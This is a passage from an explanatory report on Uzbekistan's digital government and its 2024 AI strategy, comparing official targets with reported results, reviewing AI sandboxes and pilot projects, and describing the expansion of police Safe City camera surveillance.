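# Uzbekistan's AI strategy to 2030 and its digital state

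## How did Uzbekistan build its digital state and its first AI rules?

Uzbekistan is a lower-middle-income country and the most populous in Central Asia, with 38.5 million people according to the World Bank's figure for July 2026. Since 2020 the government has moved hundreds of public services onto one website. Since 2021 it has issued rules to bring artificial intelligence into farming, banking, hospitals and its own offices.

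Almost all of this policy comes from the president. Shavkat Mirziyoyev, in office since 2016, signs decrees and resolutions that bind ministries and companies without a vote in parliament, and the Cabinet of Ministers then writes the detailed procedures. Parliament acted almost five years after the first presidential resolution on AI. Its statute of January 2026, described in gov.uz's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), added general principles for the use of AI to the existing law on informatisation.

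The Ministry of Digital Technologies runs AI policy from day to day. It was formerly called the Ministry for the Development of Information Technologies and Communications. The Coordination Commission, chaired by Prime Minister Abdulla Aripov, sits above the ministry. It approves lists of projects and checks whether ministries have carried them out. Companies mostly deal with IT Park, a state body that registers technology firms as "residents" and gives them tax and customs benefits. IT Park also removes firms from the register, and it reports that 631 have lost resident status since 2021.

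### Digital Uzbekistan 2030

In April 2020 the President of Uzbekistan (2020) ordered the digital economy's share of GDP to double by 2023. A decree in October approved the national digitalisation strategy, Digital Uzbekistan 2030, with a road map for carrying it out and programmes for regions and industries in 2020–2022. Those programmes covered more than 400 information systems, electronic services and other software products, according to UzDaily's *It will be possible to pay mandatory payments online* (2020). The strategy's priorities are digital infrastructure, electronic government, the digital economy, a domestic software market and IT education.

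Uzbekistan's early targets included raising high-speed mobile coverage from 78% to 95% and adding 20,000 km of new fibre-optic line by 2022, according to the SAMENA Council's *Industry Updates*, a telecoms industry bulletin. *Узбекистан на пороге новых цифровых перемен*, from Uzbekistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also lists 104 e-government projects and 60% of public services in electronic form as goals for that year.

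The 2022 goal of 60% looks optimistic given the targets in later documents. In July 2025 the government aimed to have 70% of services digitised the following year. The current plan aims for 75% in 2027, 80% in 2028 and eventually more than 90%. The definitions may have changed between documents. If they did not, either the government missed the 2022 goal or it expected to need four years to add ten percentage points.

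### How my.gov.uz works

People access government services online through the Unified Portal of Interactive Public Services, my.gov.uz. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls it the single point of access to all electronic government services in the country. Users sign in with a digital identity from a separate system, id.egov.uz. Most applications need records that other agencies hold, such as proof of address or tax status. An Integration Platform links the agencies' databases, so one office can fetch a record from another instead of sending the citizen to collect a certificate. A Unified Billing system collects any fee. Digital copies of documents carry legal force, so people don't have to queue for paper versions.

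Much of the digital state's work is data exchange that users don't see. In dgov.uz's *Digital Government*, which presents the government's strategy to 2028, planners expect the Integration Platform to handle about 4.2 billion data exchanges in 2027, compared with 43 million services delivered through the portal. The data links still have gaps. A Unified Population Register was among the plans officials presented in January 2026, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks for digital technologies development reviewed* (2026).

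The table compares results with targets. The results come from three sources: the President of Uzbekistan's *Plans in digital technologies presented* (2025), which summarises a July 2025 briefing; the annual report of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) (2026); and the United Nations' country page, *Uzbekistan*. The targets for 2027 and 2028 come from dgov.uz, and the figure of 900 services comes from the January 2026 briefing.

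| Measure | Result | Who reports it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services online | 760 (July 2025) | President of Uzbekistan | 900 (2026), 970 (2027), 1,060 (2028) |
| People using digital services, 2024 | 10 million | President of Uzbekistan | none given |
| People using digital services, 2025 | 12.8 million | UNDP | 14.8 million portal users (2027), 17 million (2028) |
| Place in the UN E-Government Development Index | 87th (2020), 69th (2022), 63rd (2024) | United Nations | top 30 (2030) |

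The UN index combines online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital, and it is the measure the government cares about most. *Digital Uzbekistan 2030 Strategy and E-Government Development* notes that the country's 2024 score of 0.7999 put it in the "very high" group for the first time and beat the 0.75 planned for 2025. Uzbekistan did rise in the ranking, but measuring from 2020 slightly overstates its progress because the country had ranked 80th in 2016 and 81st in 2018, so the first few places it gained after 2020 only recovered lost ground.

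The government says Uzbekistan ranks 55th for 2026, the exact target officials had set a year earlier. It published that rank on 7 July, in the President of Uzbekistan's *Measures to implement a unified digital platform in public administration considered* (2026). The UN released its 2026 survey more than four months later, on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The figure may well be right, but when it was published in July it rested on the government's word. The new survey itself ranked Tashkent 37th of 194 cities for local online services, up 58 places in two years, according to UZ24's *Toshkent elektron hukumat xizmatlari bo‘yicha dunyoning 37-eng yaxshi shahri deb topildi* (2026), which cited the city administration's press service.

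Other rankings vary widely, depending on what they measure. The World Bank's GovTech index, which covers government systems, online services and the institutions behind them, placed Uzbekistan 9th in 2025, up 71 places since 2020, according to UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Enters Global Top 10 in World Bank GovTech Index*. *Saudiya birinchi, Oʻzbekiston 88,8 ball* (Matnazarov, 2026) reports that the country scored 88.8 points in the ITU's 2026 connectivity index, against 94.4 for both Russia and China. The Network Readiness Index's *Uzbekistan* ranks it 72nd overall. The state has built good lines, and the country ranks 7th for fibre subscriptions and 18th for international bandwidth. But many people still lack the signal or the phone to use them, and it ranks 91st for the share of people within reach of at least a 3G signal and 108th for the price of a handset.

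### What the figures leave out

About a third of the population, 12.8 million people, used digital services in 2025, but the headline numbers do not show where they live. Only 50.6% of Uzbeks live in towns and cities, according to *BTI 2026* (2026), a country report by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, so a service that works well in Tashkent may reach few of the other half. A July 2026 decree orders an update of Digital Uzbekistan 2030 that should bring 99% broadband coverage and satellite links for remote and underserved areas, according to gov.uz's *Strategic Planning and State Oversight in the Digital Technologies Sector* (2026).

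Most of the technology industry's activity is also in Tashkent, as officials conceded at the July 2025 briefing. Companies in IT Park employed 51,991 people in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times as many as in 2022, but siat.stat.uz's *Number of employees with Labour Book of IT Park participants* shows only 540 of them in Karakalpakstan, the large autonomous republic in the west, and 327 in Navoi region.

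The quality of the services is harder to judge. The count of 760 services doesn't show how many applications fail, how long an answer takes, or how many people give up halfway and go to an office. In a count of users, someone who downloads one certificate a year counts the same as someone who runs a business through the portal. Some of the targets seem to be simple calculations. For example, dgov.uz's 2027 goal for the mobile app is 727.5 services, which is three quarters of 970.

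This matters more as the state closes other ways to get services. The government eventually wants to provide half of its services only through the portal. To use them, a villager without a smartphone would depend on a neighbour or official willing to help.

### The first AI resolution

On 17 February 2021, the President of Uzbekistan (2021) signed resolution No. 4996, on conditions for the faster introduction of AI. The OECD's AI policy catalogue entry, *Resolution About Measures for Creation of Conditions for the Accelerated Implementation* (2025), calls it the country's first decree on AI and lists it as binding and active.

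The resolution approved a programme for 2021–2022, with pilot projects in nine fields:

- **Agriculture:** monitoring soil and crops with satellite data, and tracking combine harvesters.
- **Banking:** supervising commercial banks, assessing credit risk and identifying customers by their faces.
- **Public finance:** analysing budget spending, pensions and benefits.
- **Tax:** spotting unusual patterns in companies' payments.
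- **Transport:** warning train drivers of danger, planning bus routes and watching congestion.
- **Energy:** forecasting production and consumption.
- **Health:** finding pneumonia on lung scans and early breast cancer on mammograms.
- **Pharmaceuticals:** predicting demand for medicines.
- **Electronic government:** face recognition for people who sign in to services remotely.

To support the pilots, the president merged two university centres in Tashkent into a Research Institute for the Development of Digital Technologies and Artificial Intelligence. The ministry gained an AI department of 15 people, but its posts came from those same centres, so the state mostly reorganised the experts it already had. Kun.uz's *Artificial Intelligence Development Alliance to appear in Uzbekistan* reported that state bodies, commercial banks and large industrial firms formed a Joint Alliance to share development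 costs. The resolution also required officials to bring in specialists from Sber, the Russian banking and technology group, to advise on AI and on drafting the rules.

The text names the official responsible for most tasks, sets deadlines for many, and makes two ministers personally responsible for the whole. Deadlines still slipped. The Coordination Commission had until 1 December 2021 to submit a national AI strategy, but the president did not approve one until October 2024, almost three years later.

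That document, the President of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the government's own account of what the 2021 resolution achieved. Fifteen universities and institutes introduced courses on applied AI. Twelve admitted 572 students to AI degrees from the 2023/24 academic year, 62 of them at master's level. The research institute and a platform for state data opened. The document reports experimental pilot projects in eight sectors but gives no error rates, savings, or numbers of hospitals or farms.

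Several of the same projects appear again a few pages later as work still to do: detecting pneumonia on lung scans and breast cancer on mammograms, remote sensing of crops, and face recognition for public services. The simpler reading is that the pilots ran but most never went beyond the pilot stage, though some of the later projects may be larger versions of them.

### The special regime

The February resolution also gave a group of ministries until 1 June 2021 to propose a special legal regime for experiments with AI. Such regimes are common in financial regulation, where they are usually called regulatory sandboxes. A firm tests a product on real customers, under supervision, while the regulator suspends some of the rules that would otherwise prevent the test. The president created the regime by a resolution of 26 August 2021, and the Cabinet of Ministers set out the procedure in resolution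 No. 717 of 29 November.

The regime is open to IT Park residents that work on AI, according to IT Park's *Special mode in the field of artificial intelligence* (2021). A firm from outside would have to become a resident first. Participants receive four benefits:

- They may operate, as an experiment, outside established legal restrictions, including currency, tax and banking rules.
- They pay half the usual fee for permits.
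- They recover what they spend on training and retraining their staff.
- They can obtain information from ministries for their pilot projects, including anonymised personal data but excluding state secrets.

Sources disagree about who compensates whom for training. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan to set a special regime in the field of artificial intelligence* reports that participants compensate the state, while IT Park reports that the state compensates participants. IT Park's version is more plausible, since the February resolution had asked for a programme to subsidise companies' retraining costs.

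Suppose a company of twelve people in Bukhara, already an IT Park resident, has written a program that uses past harvests to predict whether a small farmer will repay a loan. It wants to spend a year lending based on those predictions, but suppose banking rules would normally forbid this. The company applies through IT Park's web platform, and the ministry has five working days for a preliminary technical review. The project then goes to an Expert Council attached to the ministry and to the Coordination Commission. Based on their conclusions, the ministry registers the company or refuses it.

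The application would fail if the Bukhara company had unpaid taxes, was bankrupt or was in liquidation. The remaining risk is that the Expert Council could reject the project as "morally obsolete, unpromising or insignificant". ("Morally obsolete" is a literal translation of a Russian phrase for outdated technology.) The council could do so if it thought the banks already had better scoring software, and it would be hard to prove the council wrong.

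If the company is accepted, it can start lending and ask the agriculture and finance ministries for anonymised records to improve its program. For a small firm, that data may be worth more than the tax relief, because it has no other way to get it. But IT Park's list of grounds for refusal doesn't include risk to the farmers. Its summary also doesn't mention a time limit, a duty to report mistakes, or a rule on who pays if the program turns away people who would have repaid. The full Cabinet resolution may cover some of this.

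### Who used it, and what UNDP says is missing

It is unknown how many real companies followed this route. Officials expect the number of IT Park residents working in AI to reach 300 in 2026, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026). Those firms could apply to the special regime, but the figure doesn't show whether any did.

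The indirect evidence suggests that the regime has been little used. The government's 2024 account of its progress on AI has no entry for it. UNDP's *AI Sandboxes in Uzbekistan* (2025), a guide for officials who might set up such test zones, leaves it out of a table of nine sandbox initiatives in the country. The guide places Uzbekistan at the "scoping stage" of AI sandboxes, although the country had created one four years earlier. The research for the guide included interviews with 14 experts and five survey responses, but no discussions of the subject with officials of the responsible ministries, so the omission may be an oversight. Neither document mentions a repeal, and the regime may well remain in force with few participants or none.

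The government has kept adding sandboxes. Cabinet resolution No. 617 of November 2023 set up a general one for e-commerce, transport and logistics, agriculture, industry and construction. It allows tests of up to three years and gives officials 30 days to review an application, which must include measures to protect customers. Foreign digital companies have a separate special regime inside IT Park, for up to five years according to UzA's *The International Center for Digital Technologies to be opened*, but until 2100 according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *International Digital Technology Center to launch in Uzbekistan with incentives for companies*.

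UNDP's informants criticised the 2023 sandbox, which some found too broad, slow, poorly suited to AI and unclear about who does what. Their main complaint was that the existing sandboxes lower the cost of entering a market and speed up approvals but don't address the problems particular to AI: access to data, responsibility for what an algorithm decides, and ways to evaluate a model. The criticism about data applies less to the 2021 regime, which promised anonymised state records, but the other two apply closely, at least as IT Park describes the rules.

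The guide finds a similar gap in the wider rules. The 2024 strategy endorses fairness, transparency and human oversight, but the government had not turned these principles into standard documentation, benchmarks or anything else a company could test itself against. There was no set procedure for assessing risks, certifying systems or monitoring them once on sale. UNDP wrote the guide before the January 2026 statute, but general principles like those in the statute would not by themselves fill the gap.

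UNDP attached a draft decree to show what a fuller system might look like. Each regulator would run its own AI sandbox, and the Ministry of Digital Technologies would coordinate them. The Central Bank, for example, would supervise lending experiments, and the health ministry would supervise medical ones. Tests would typically last no more than 24 months. Any exemption from the law would have to be temporary, public and reversible, with safeguards for users and an agreement on liability. The imagined lender in Bukhara would have to report incidents and user complaints during the test. The regulator would then publish its assessment and decide whether to expand, change or stop the experiment.

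## What does the 2024 AI strategy promise, and what has been delivered?

The president approved the strategy on 14 October 2024 and made the Minister of Digital Technologies, Sherzod Shermatov, personally responsible for carrying it out. Shermatov reported on progress to the lower house of parliament on 24 November 2026, five weeks before the first set of targets falls due. The table compares the main targets in the legal text, the President of Uzbekistan's *Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies until 2030* (2024), with the results Shermatov reported, as summarised by the state news agency in UzA's *Sunʼiy intellektni rivojlantirişda qanday çoralar körilmoqda?* (2026).

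| Measure | Starting point | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | Reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services | $10 million | $200 million | $500 million | $1.5 billion | 895 billion soums, from IT Park residents |
| Share of portal services that use AI | none listed | 1% | 5% | 10% | no figure |
| AI projects | none listed | 57 | 100 | 185 | more than 100 started |
| AI companies in IT Park | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 240 |
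| AI laboratories | none listed | 6 | 8 | 10 | 3 opened at universities |
| Place in the Government AI Readiness Index | 87 | 75 | 65 | 50 | 62 |

IT Park already has almost five times the strategy's 2030 target for AI companies. Either the target was very cautious or officials now count a wider group of firms. The share of portal services that use AI is harder to check. Officials planned to put AI into more than 50 services while expanding the total to 900, according to Fergana's *Supercomputer Launch in Uzbekistan to Enable AI Laboratories at 15 Universities*. That would be over 5%, enough to meet the 2028 target, but the minister gave no share. The strategy also doesn't define an AI-based service, so a chatbot on the application page might count.

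The targets for 2028 and 2030 may change. According to gov.uz, the July 2026 decree on updating Digital Uzbekistan 2030 also orders an update of the AI strategy but keeps the 10% goal for portal services.

### How the strategy is meant to work

The Reconstruction and Development Fund, a state investment fund, lends the ministry $50 million interest-free for five years from January 2025. The Coordination Commission must decide how to assess the social and economic effects of the projects the loan funds. Neither the minister's report nor the president's 2026 briefings on AI mention any results of this assessment.

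The priority sectors are banking and finance, tax and customs, health, agriculture, and energy. State-owned banks receive the most direct orders. They must use AI to assess borrowers, manage risk and prevent fraud, and each must send at least one manager abroad every year for AI training.

A new Centre for the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Economy, inside the ministry, reviews software that uses AI. The resolution sets no criteria for the review and doesn't limit it to state systems, though that is probably the intent. State bodies and state companies must give the centre access to their databases on request, except for legally protected data.

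The centre is supposed to fund itself eventually. It may sell services, carry out projects under contract, and take shares in startups in return for computing power. It could therefore review software from a company it partly owns, and the resolution has no rule for that.

AI systems learn from examples, so the strategy lists 25 datasets that agencies must supply. They include soil composition, bus movements, road accidents, pictures of cracked buildings, speech recordings and scans of human organs. Agencies had until 1 May 2025 to hand over the data, anonymised where necessary, and the ministry had until 1 September to build a single database. Seven of the datasets, all from the Ministry of Health, depended on an information system that did not yet exist.

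Both dates passed with much of this work undone. In October 2025 ministries still kept their data on different servers and in different formats, which held back AI, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *The implementation of artificial intelligence technologies to be elevated to a new level* (2025). The president told officials to move 55 databases into one data centre by the end of that year. In August 2026 he was still ordering an inventory of ministries' data.

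The action plan for 2024–2026 contains 21 tasks with deadlines. Many require officials to study foreign experience, draft an act, agree it with other ministries and send it to the Cabinet. The ethics rules, for example, were due at the Cabinet in January 2026. A ministry can finish a task like this on time even if no hospital or farm uses AI. Other tasks require equipment, including a computing cluster (purchase by April 2026), database servers (June 2026) and laboratories at six named institutions, all in Tashkent.

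### New targets and more money in October 2025

A year after approving the strategy, the president raised its targets. Decree No. 189 of 22 October 2025 calls for at least 100 AI projects and 15 university laboratories by the end of 2026, according to UzDaily's *President of Uzbekistan Approves Measures for AI Development*. The strategy's targets for that date were 57 projects and six laboratories. The decree also aims for more than $1 billion of foreign investment in AI infrastructure by 2030, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan to launch national AI portal and attract $1 billion in investments* (2025).

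At a meeting the day before, the president made the deputy ministers in charge of digitalisation responsible for AI as well. Khokims, who head regions, districts and cities, were to get advisers on digitalisation and AI. By August 2026 officials had chosen 222 advisers from 500 candidates. The decree makes the use of AI part of each state body's digital rating, and ministries compete twice a year for the best AI project. This gives them more reason to start projects than to admit that one has failed.

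Resolution No. 320 of 30 October 2025 added $100 million for 2026 and 2027, again from the Reconstruction and Development Fund. Half of it is a grant for AI in state bodies, according to the news site Yuz.uz, and the other half goes to two venture funds. The Coordination Commission divides the money. State bodies had only a month, until 1 December 2025, to propose projects. They can hire a company from an official register or hold an open competition.

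In November 2026, members of parliament were still asking for a single register of AI software, linked to the state procurement portal, by 1 February 2027. If they meant the register in the 2025 acts, an important part of the purchasing system was missing a year later. Officials have also announced another $100 million to help businesses adopt AI, according to Telecompaper's *Uzbekistan unveils USD 100 mln push to bring AI into businesses*.

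### The state supercomputer

The strategy gave the ministry until 1 May 2026 to start up computing capacity for AI. That day, the president's office announced in *Artificial intelligence and digitalization priorities reviewed* (President of Uzbekistan, 2026) that a $24 million cluster of GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations, "has been established". Both the president's office and the minister later dated the launch to July.

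TOP500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, included the machine in its June list, so it was already working before the formal launch. The launch was about two months late, but the hardware was ready sooner and may have met the deadline.

TOP500 measured the machine at 4.45 petaflops, or 4.45 quadrillion calculations a second, and ranked it 321st. By November it had fallen to 343rd, according to TOP500's *Ministry of Digital Technologies of the Republic of Uzbekistan*. Neighbouring Kazakhstan has a much larger machine, which ranked 86th, according to Gov.kz's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*.

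In October 2025 the president's office spoke of $50 million for "16 supercomputers". These were probably 16 servers that together form one supercomputer, since the 20,736 processor cores in the TOP500 entry match the total for 16 Nvidia DGX B200 servers.

The cluster reached 90% utilisation within a month, according to the president's office. That suggests demand, though it doesn't show who used the cluster or what they made with it. Health projects have their own small cluster of 16 Nvidia H200 cards, and the ministry has signed an $8 million contract for more health and education servers.

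Members of parliament want 24 servers with 192 graphics cards by the end of 2026, and a new cluster of more than 7 exaflops in 2027. The 2027 figure is over 1,500 times the present cluster's, but the two almost certainly use different scales. Sellers of AI hardware usually count low-precision calculations, which are faster than the high-precision ones TOP500 counts.

### Projects started and projects in use

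Uzbekistan seems to have reached its 2028 target for the number of projects two years early, but the official figures don't show how many systems are in daily use and how many are still in development. The strategy's target is for projects "implemented", while the minister told parliament that work had begun on more than 100. In May 2026 the president's office counted about 100 practical projects under way and more than 200 pilots.

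The Cabinet's list of priority projects for 2025–2026 includes software that looks for tumours on scans, a digital assistant for doctors, forecasts of demand for medicines, wheat and cotton forecasts from satellite images, and a search for good places to put solar panels, according to Yuz.uz. Organisations under the Ministry of Digital Technologies run 64 of the 86 projects, while other ministries and agencies, which include most of the intended users, run the remaining 22.

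The government has published results for very few projects. The most detailed come from a copper-processing plant at the Almalyk Mining and Metallurgical Complex, where a system analyses the production chain in real time. According to the president's office, the system cut energy use by 10% and production costs by 15%, and raised labour productivity by 10%. The office did not say over what period it measured these changes or what else the plant had changed.

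The medical results are less convincing. The president's office reported in *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in economic and social sectors* (December 2025) that AI had cut the time needed to diagnose stroke and breast cancer by 80%. It did not say how many hospitals or patients were involved, or how often the faster diagnoses were wrong. Five months later, the same office listed early detection of both conditions among its plans. The earlier result may have come from a few hospitals testing the software before a wider launch. Breast-cancer detection had already been on the government's list in 2021.

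The Uzbek language corpus is a more concrete result. It contains 6.5 million documents and 6.1 billion words, which developers can use to teach AI systems the language. The minister also gave its size as 20 billion tokens, the pieces into which a language model breaks words. The largest models train on trillions of tokens, so the corpus is better suited to improving an existing model's Uzbek than to building a large model from scratch. The minister did not say whether private companies may use it.

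### Are AI sales on target?

In August 2026 officials expected IT Park's AI companies to sell services worth 2 trillion soums during the year. That is about $170 million, roughly 15% below the $200 million target. The dollar figure is an estimate based on two rounded exchange rates. The ticker on The Times of Central Asia's *NVIDIA* page showed one soum at $0.00009 on 24 September, which gives $180 million, and the ticker on its *Uzbekistan Partners with NVIDIA to Build National AI Infrastructure* (2025) showed $0.00008 on 1 December, which gives $160 million. A rate near $0.000085, which gives $170 million, would fit either.

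Actual sales are much lower. The 895 billion soums that the minister reported in November come to about $76 million, and he did not say what period this covers. Even if it covers only the first nine months of 2026, the same pace would bring the year's total to about 1.2 trillion soums, or roughly $100 million, which is half the target.

The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, however. The strategy counts AI products and services without limiting them to IT Park, so the target should also cover a bank or state company that develops and sells its own system. The IT Park figure leaves those out, but it may include ordinary programming work by firms that IT Park classes as AI companies.

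The same firms reported exports of $75 million, almost exactly the value of all their services. If the total includes exports, foreign customers bought nearly everything, and the total is weak evidence of how much AI Uzbek businesses use. If exports are separate, total sales were about $150 million, much closer to the target.

### Certificates, laboratories and skills

*“Five Million Uzbek AI Prompters” project launches* (President of Uzbekistan, 2025) describes a training project for five million people that the president opened in November 2025. Officials now call the project "Five Million AI Leaders". More than 1.6 million young people had received certificates by November 2026.

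Most participants took a beginner's course. A breakdown from May 2026 shows more than a million people at basic level, over 300,000 at intermediate level and 1,500 at professional level, or about one in every 900. A basic course may well help an accountant or a teacher use a chatbot sensibly, but it doesn't prepare anyone to build a system that reads mammograms.

The programme has also slowed. The number of certificates rose from about 1.5 million in early August to 1.6 million in late November. At that rate, the remaining 3.4 million would take about ten years. The July decree sets a deadline of 2030, but in August the president asked officials to finish within two years.

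The strategy's own target for specialists is far smaller, at 1,000 by 2030, up from a baseline of 572. But 572 is also the number of students admitted to AI degrees in 2023/24, so the strategy seems to count new students as trained specialists. The state news agency, UzA, acknowledged in *O‘zbekiston sun’iy intellektni qanday joriy qilmoqda?* (October 2026) that the country lacks machine-learning specialists, data engineers and teachers who can train them to international standards.

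Laboratories should help to fill this gap, but officials count them in different ways. In August the president's office mentioned more than 20 AI laboratories, while in November the minister reported three new ones at universities, far short of the 15 planned there by the end of 2026. The August figure may include laboratories at companies and research institutes. Tashkent University of Information Technologies has received a GPU cluster, according to Telecompaper's *Uzbekistan opens new AI cluster at Tashkent IT university*.

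Schools began using seven new AI textbooks in the 2026/27 school year, but according to the president's office, 69% of schools have no Wi-Fi, 2,000 have no computer laboratory, and 5,000 computer laboratories are out of date. The office wants to fix these problems by 2030.

On 3 December 2026 the president said the training programmes had helped the country reach 300,000 digital jobs this year, its goal for 2030, and set a new goal of 1.5 million well-paid jobs, according to UzA's *“Beş million sunʼiy intellekt yetakçisi” dasturi öz natijasini bermoqda* (2026). The 300,000 figure probably includes the self-employed, because in May the sector had 108,800 employees and 181,000 self-employed people, a total of almost 290,000.

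### What rank 62 measures

The British consultancy Oxford Insights scores how ready governments are to develop AI and use it for the public good. Its Government AI Readiness Index covers public administration, technology and infrastructure, human capital and the environment for innovation, according to UzA's *O‘zbekiston sun’iy intellektda* (2026). Uzbekistan ranked 87th in 2023, 70th in 2024 and 62nd of 195 countries in 2025.

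These ranks depend little on working AI services, as their dates show. In the index for 2024, the year the president signed the strategy, Uzbekistan had already beaten its 2026 target of 75th place. The 2025 rank came before the supercomputer and most of the current projects. Having a strategy probably helped, since UNDP links the 2024 score of 53.45 to strong strategic direction and notes gaps in infrastructure, data governance and the capacity to carry out plans.

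A government can raise its readiness score by adopting laws, setting up a centre and buying computers. These steps are useful, but the index doesn't measure whether patients get more accurate diagnoses or farmers get better forecasts. A country's rank also depends on how fast others improve. Uzbekistan's action plan makes improving the ranking a task in itself, and requires the AI centre to bring in international experts and propose ways to move up.

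### What holds companies back

The best outside evidence on business use is UNDP's *Adoption of AI in the Private Sector in Uzbekistan* (2025). UNDP produced it jointly with the Ministry of Economy and Finance, so it isn't fully independent, but it is franker than the government's own reports. Like UNDP's sandbox guide, it is based on 14 interviews and a small survey, which is enough to identify obstacles but not to measure how common they are. The study gives no estimate of the share of companies that use AI.

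UNDP found more than 60 AI startups and companies using AI, in farming, finance, health, logistics and public services. It was most concerned about small and medium-sized firms, which make up about 92% of enterprises and employ roughly three quarters of the workforce. Many of their managers know little about AI, so they don't ask for it. Companies that want to build AI systems struggle to find specialists and often spend months retraining junior staff before those employees become productive.

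Raising money is another obstacle. Banks want collateral, which a young software company rarely has. Investors elsewhere often use contracts that turn their money into shares later, but Uzbek company law did not recognise these contracts when UNDP wrote its study. The new money for venture funds may help, though it wouldn't change the law.

Companies also complained about expensive computing, their dependence on foreign cloud providers and the shortage of Uzbek-language data. The supercomputer and the language corpus could ease these problems if private firms get access to them. The state's own rules create other obstacles. Firms must register their databases and keep citizens' personal data inside the country, and UNDP found no general framework for sharing data between companies and the government. A startup that wants to train a model on hospital scans may therefore struggle to get them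 lawfully, even if it has the computing power.

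## How do the police use cameras and AI, and what does the law protect?

The police get official data far more easily than startups do. The President of Uzbekistan reported after a visit that, by December 2023, the Tashkent police operations centre could use 7,300 video cameras and 55 databases from the health, justice and transport ministries, the Tax Committee and other bodies.

The cameras are part of Safe City, a state programme that links cameras, sensors and police command centres. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sells products under the same name, so people can easily credit it with more of the Uzbek system than it built. The programme began in 2017 and was to cover Tashkent by 2019, regional centres and large cities by 2021, and the whole country by 2023, according to Kun.uz's *Huawei may be attracted to implement the “Safe city” project in Uzbekistan*. At the end of 2018, the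 consulting firm PwC won the tender to design it. In August 2020, after the Tashkent deadline had passed, PwC and the ministries were still writing the concept and the feasibility study, according to Seyfaddini (2020) in *Uzbekistan to implement safe city project in all its regions*.

### The billion-dollar deal

Mirziyoyev visited Huawei in April 2019 during a trip to Beijing. The researcher Yau Tsz Yan reported in The Diplomat (2019) that Huawei had closed a $1 billion deal to extend surveillance in Uzbekistan. Accounts of the programme have repeated that figure ever since.

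Reports from the time of the visit describe a less definite plan, which covered more than cameras. Huawei and another Chinese firm, CITIC Guoan, "plan to invest" more than $1 billion in digital infrastructure, according to *Huawei and other Chinese companies to invest over $1 B* (Vakilov, 2019). The President of Uzbekistan listed Safe City among several projects the two sides had discussed. The money was also meant for electronic government, the IT industry and telemedicine, the analyst Umida Hashimova wrote in The Diplomat (2019).

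In June, the IT ministry's Safe City centre made a firmer agreement, setting up a joint venture with CITIC Group, a Chinese state investment company, and Costar Group, which makes optical equipment. They expected $300 million of foreign investment and planned to use Huawei's technology, according to Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan, China create a JV to realize “Safe city” project in Tashkent* (2019). The general contractor, an Uzbek-Chinese company, had a statutory fund of just $2 million. It was to finish the Tashkent system by the end of 2020 and keep half the fines from offences the system detected until it had recovered its investment, according to Kun.uz's *“Safe City” project implementation in Tashkent to be completed in 2020* (2019).

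The other well-known figure, 883 cameras, is just as uncertain. Yau described them as cameras already in Tashkent that Huawei would help to develop. Welch (2025), in *Russia and China in Central Asia's Technology Stack*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, includes more than 880 traffic cameras in what the Chinese investors had promised to install. Neither account shows that Huawei installed them.

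### What the police have now

The programme had stalled by January 2022, according to a report by the US aid agency USAID that Welch cites. In March 2024 the Interior Ministry confirmed to an Uzbek news site that Tashkent had 7,000 of its planned 16,000 cameras, close to the 7,300 reported three months earlier. In Samarkand, poor-quality cameras failed when officials switched them on.

Young programmers from an Uzbek state training project wrote Qalqon ("Shield"), the software that the Tashkent centre uses to analyse incidents and direct officers. Welch credits Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, with video surveillance in schools, face-recognition cameras on patrol buses and AI traffic monitoring. In 2018 Huawei also agreed to a pilot in Bukhara with a command centre, a data centre and face-recognition cameras. Chinese companies supplied a lot of equipment, but it is unclear how much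 of the $300 million they spent.

The network has since grown quickly under a presidential act of 2023. By January 2026, it had 42,750 "intelligent" cameras and 13 data centres, and every regional police department was using Qalqon, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *President reviews activities of Tashkent city Security Service* (2026). Some of the cameras recognise faces or number plates, though the president's office did not say how many. Officials are installing them in residential areas, schools and public places and on the roads into cities. They planned to add at least four more AI systems by the end of 2026.

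A resolution of 5 January 2026 expands the use of cameras in the mahallas, the neighbourhood communities through which much of local government works. Gov.uz's *A video surveillance system with intelligent technology is being implemented in Mirabad* (2026) attributes the resolution to the government, while Gov.uz's *Issues of Ensuring a Safe Environment in Mahallas Discussed* (2026) attributes one with the same number and date to the president, so the two are almost certainly the same act. Mirabad, a district of Tashkent, is the model for the rest of the country. In February, inspectors there checked whether cameras on streets, near schools and at mahalla entrances met the technical standards.

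Police in nine Tashkent districts also have buses with face-recognition cameras connected to the police database, according to the Tashkent Times. When the software matches a face to a wanted person, it captures the image and sends an alert with the location. Fergana's *Uzbekistan to Establish AI-Powered “Smart” Migration Centers* describes a more clerical use of AI in self-service migration centres, planned for police offices in three regions from May 2026.

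The Interior Ministry now buys from many suppliers. Its road police use 14 camera systems, including Chinese, Russian and Belarusian ones. An earlier project with the German company Atlas International brought €11.3 million of equipment to the Tashkent region, according to the Tashkent Times. Huawei is still trying to sell to the ministry. Specialists from the ministry's Safe City centre visited Huawei's Tashkent office in July 2025 and heard "several innovative proposals", according to Gov.uz's *The leadership and experts from the Center for the Development* (2025), which mentions no contract. The ministry has also met two Singaporean firms, Polytron.AI and Vizzio Technologies, according to Dusmatova's *Strengthening international cooperation in public safety*.

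Choosing several suppliers doesn't necessarily reduce dependence on China. Abbos Bobokhonov, a researcher in Tashkent whom Welch quotes, estimates that Hikvision, Dahua and two other brands hold about 95% of the Uzbek video-surveillance market. Welch also reports that experts suspect Chinese safe-city systems of sending data back to China, but he documents no such transfer from Uzbekistan.

### Exposed cameras and leaked records

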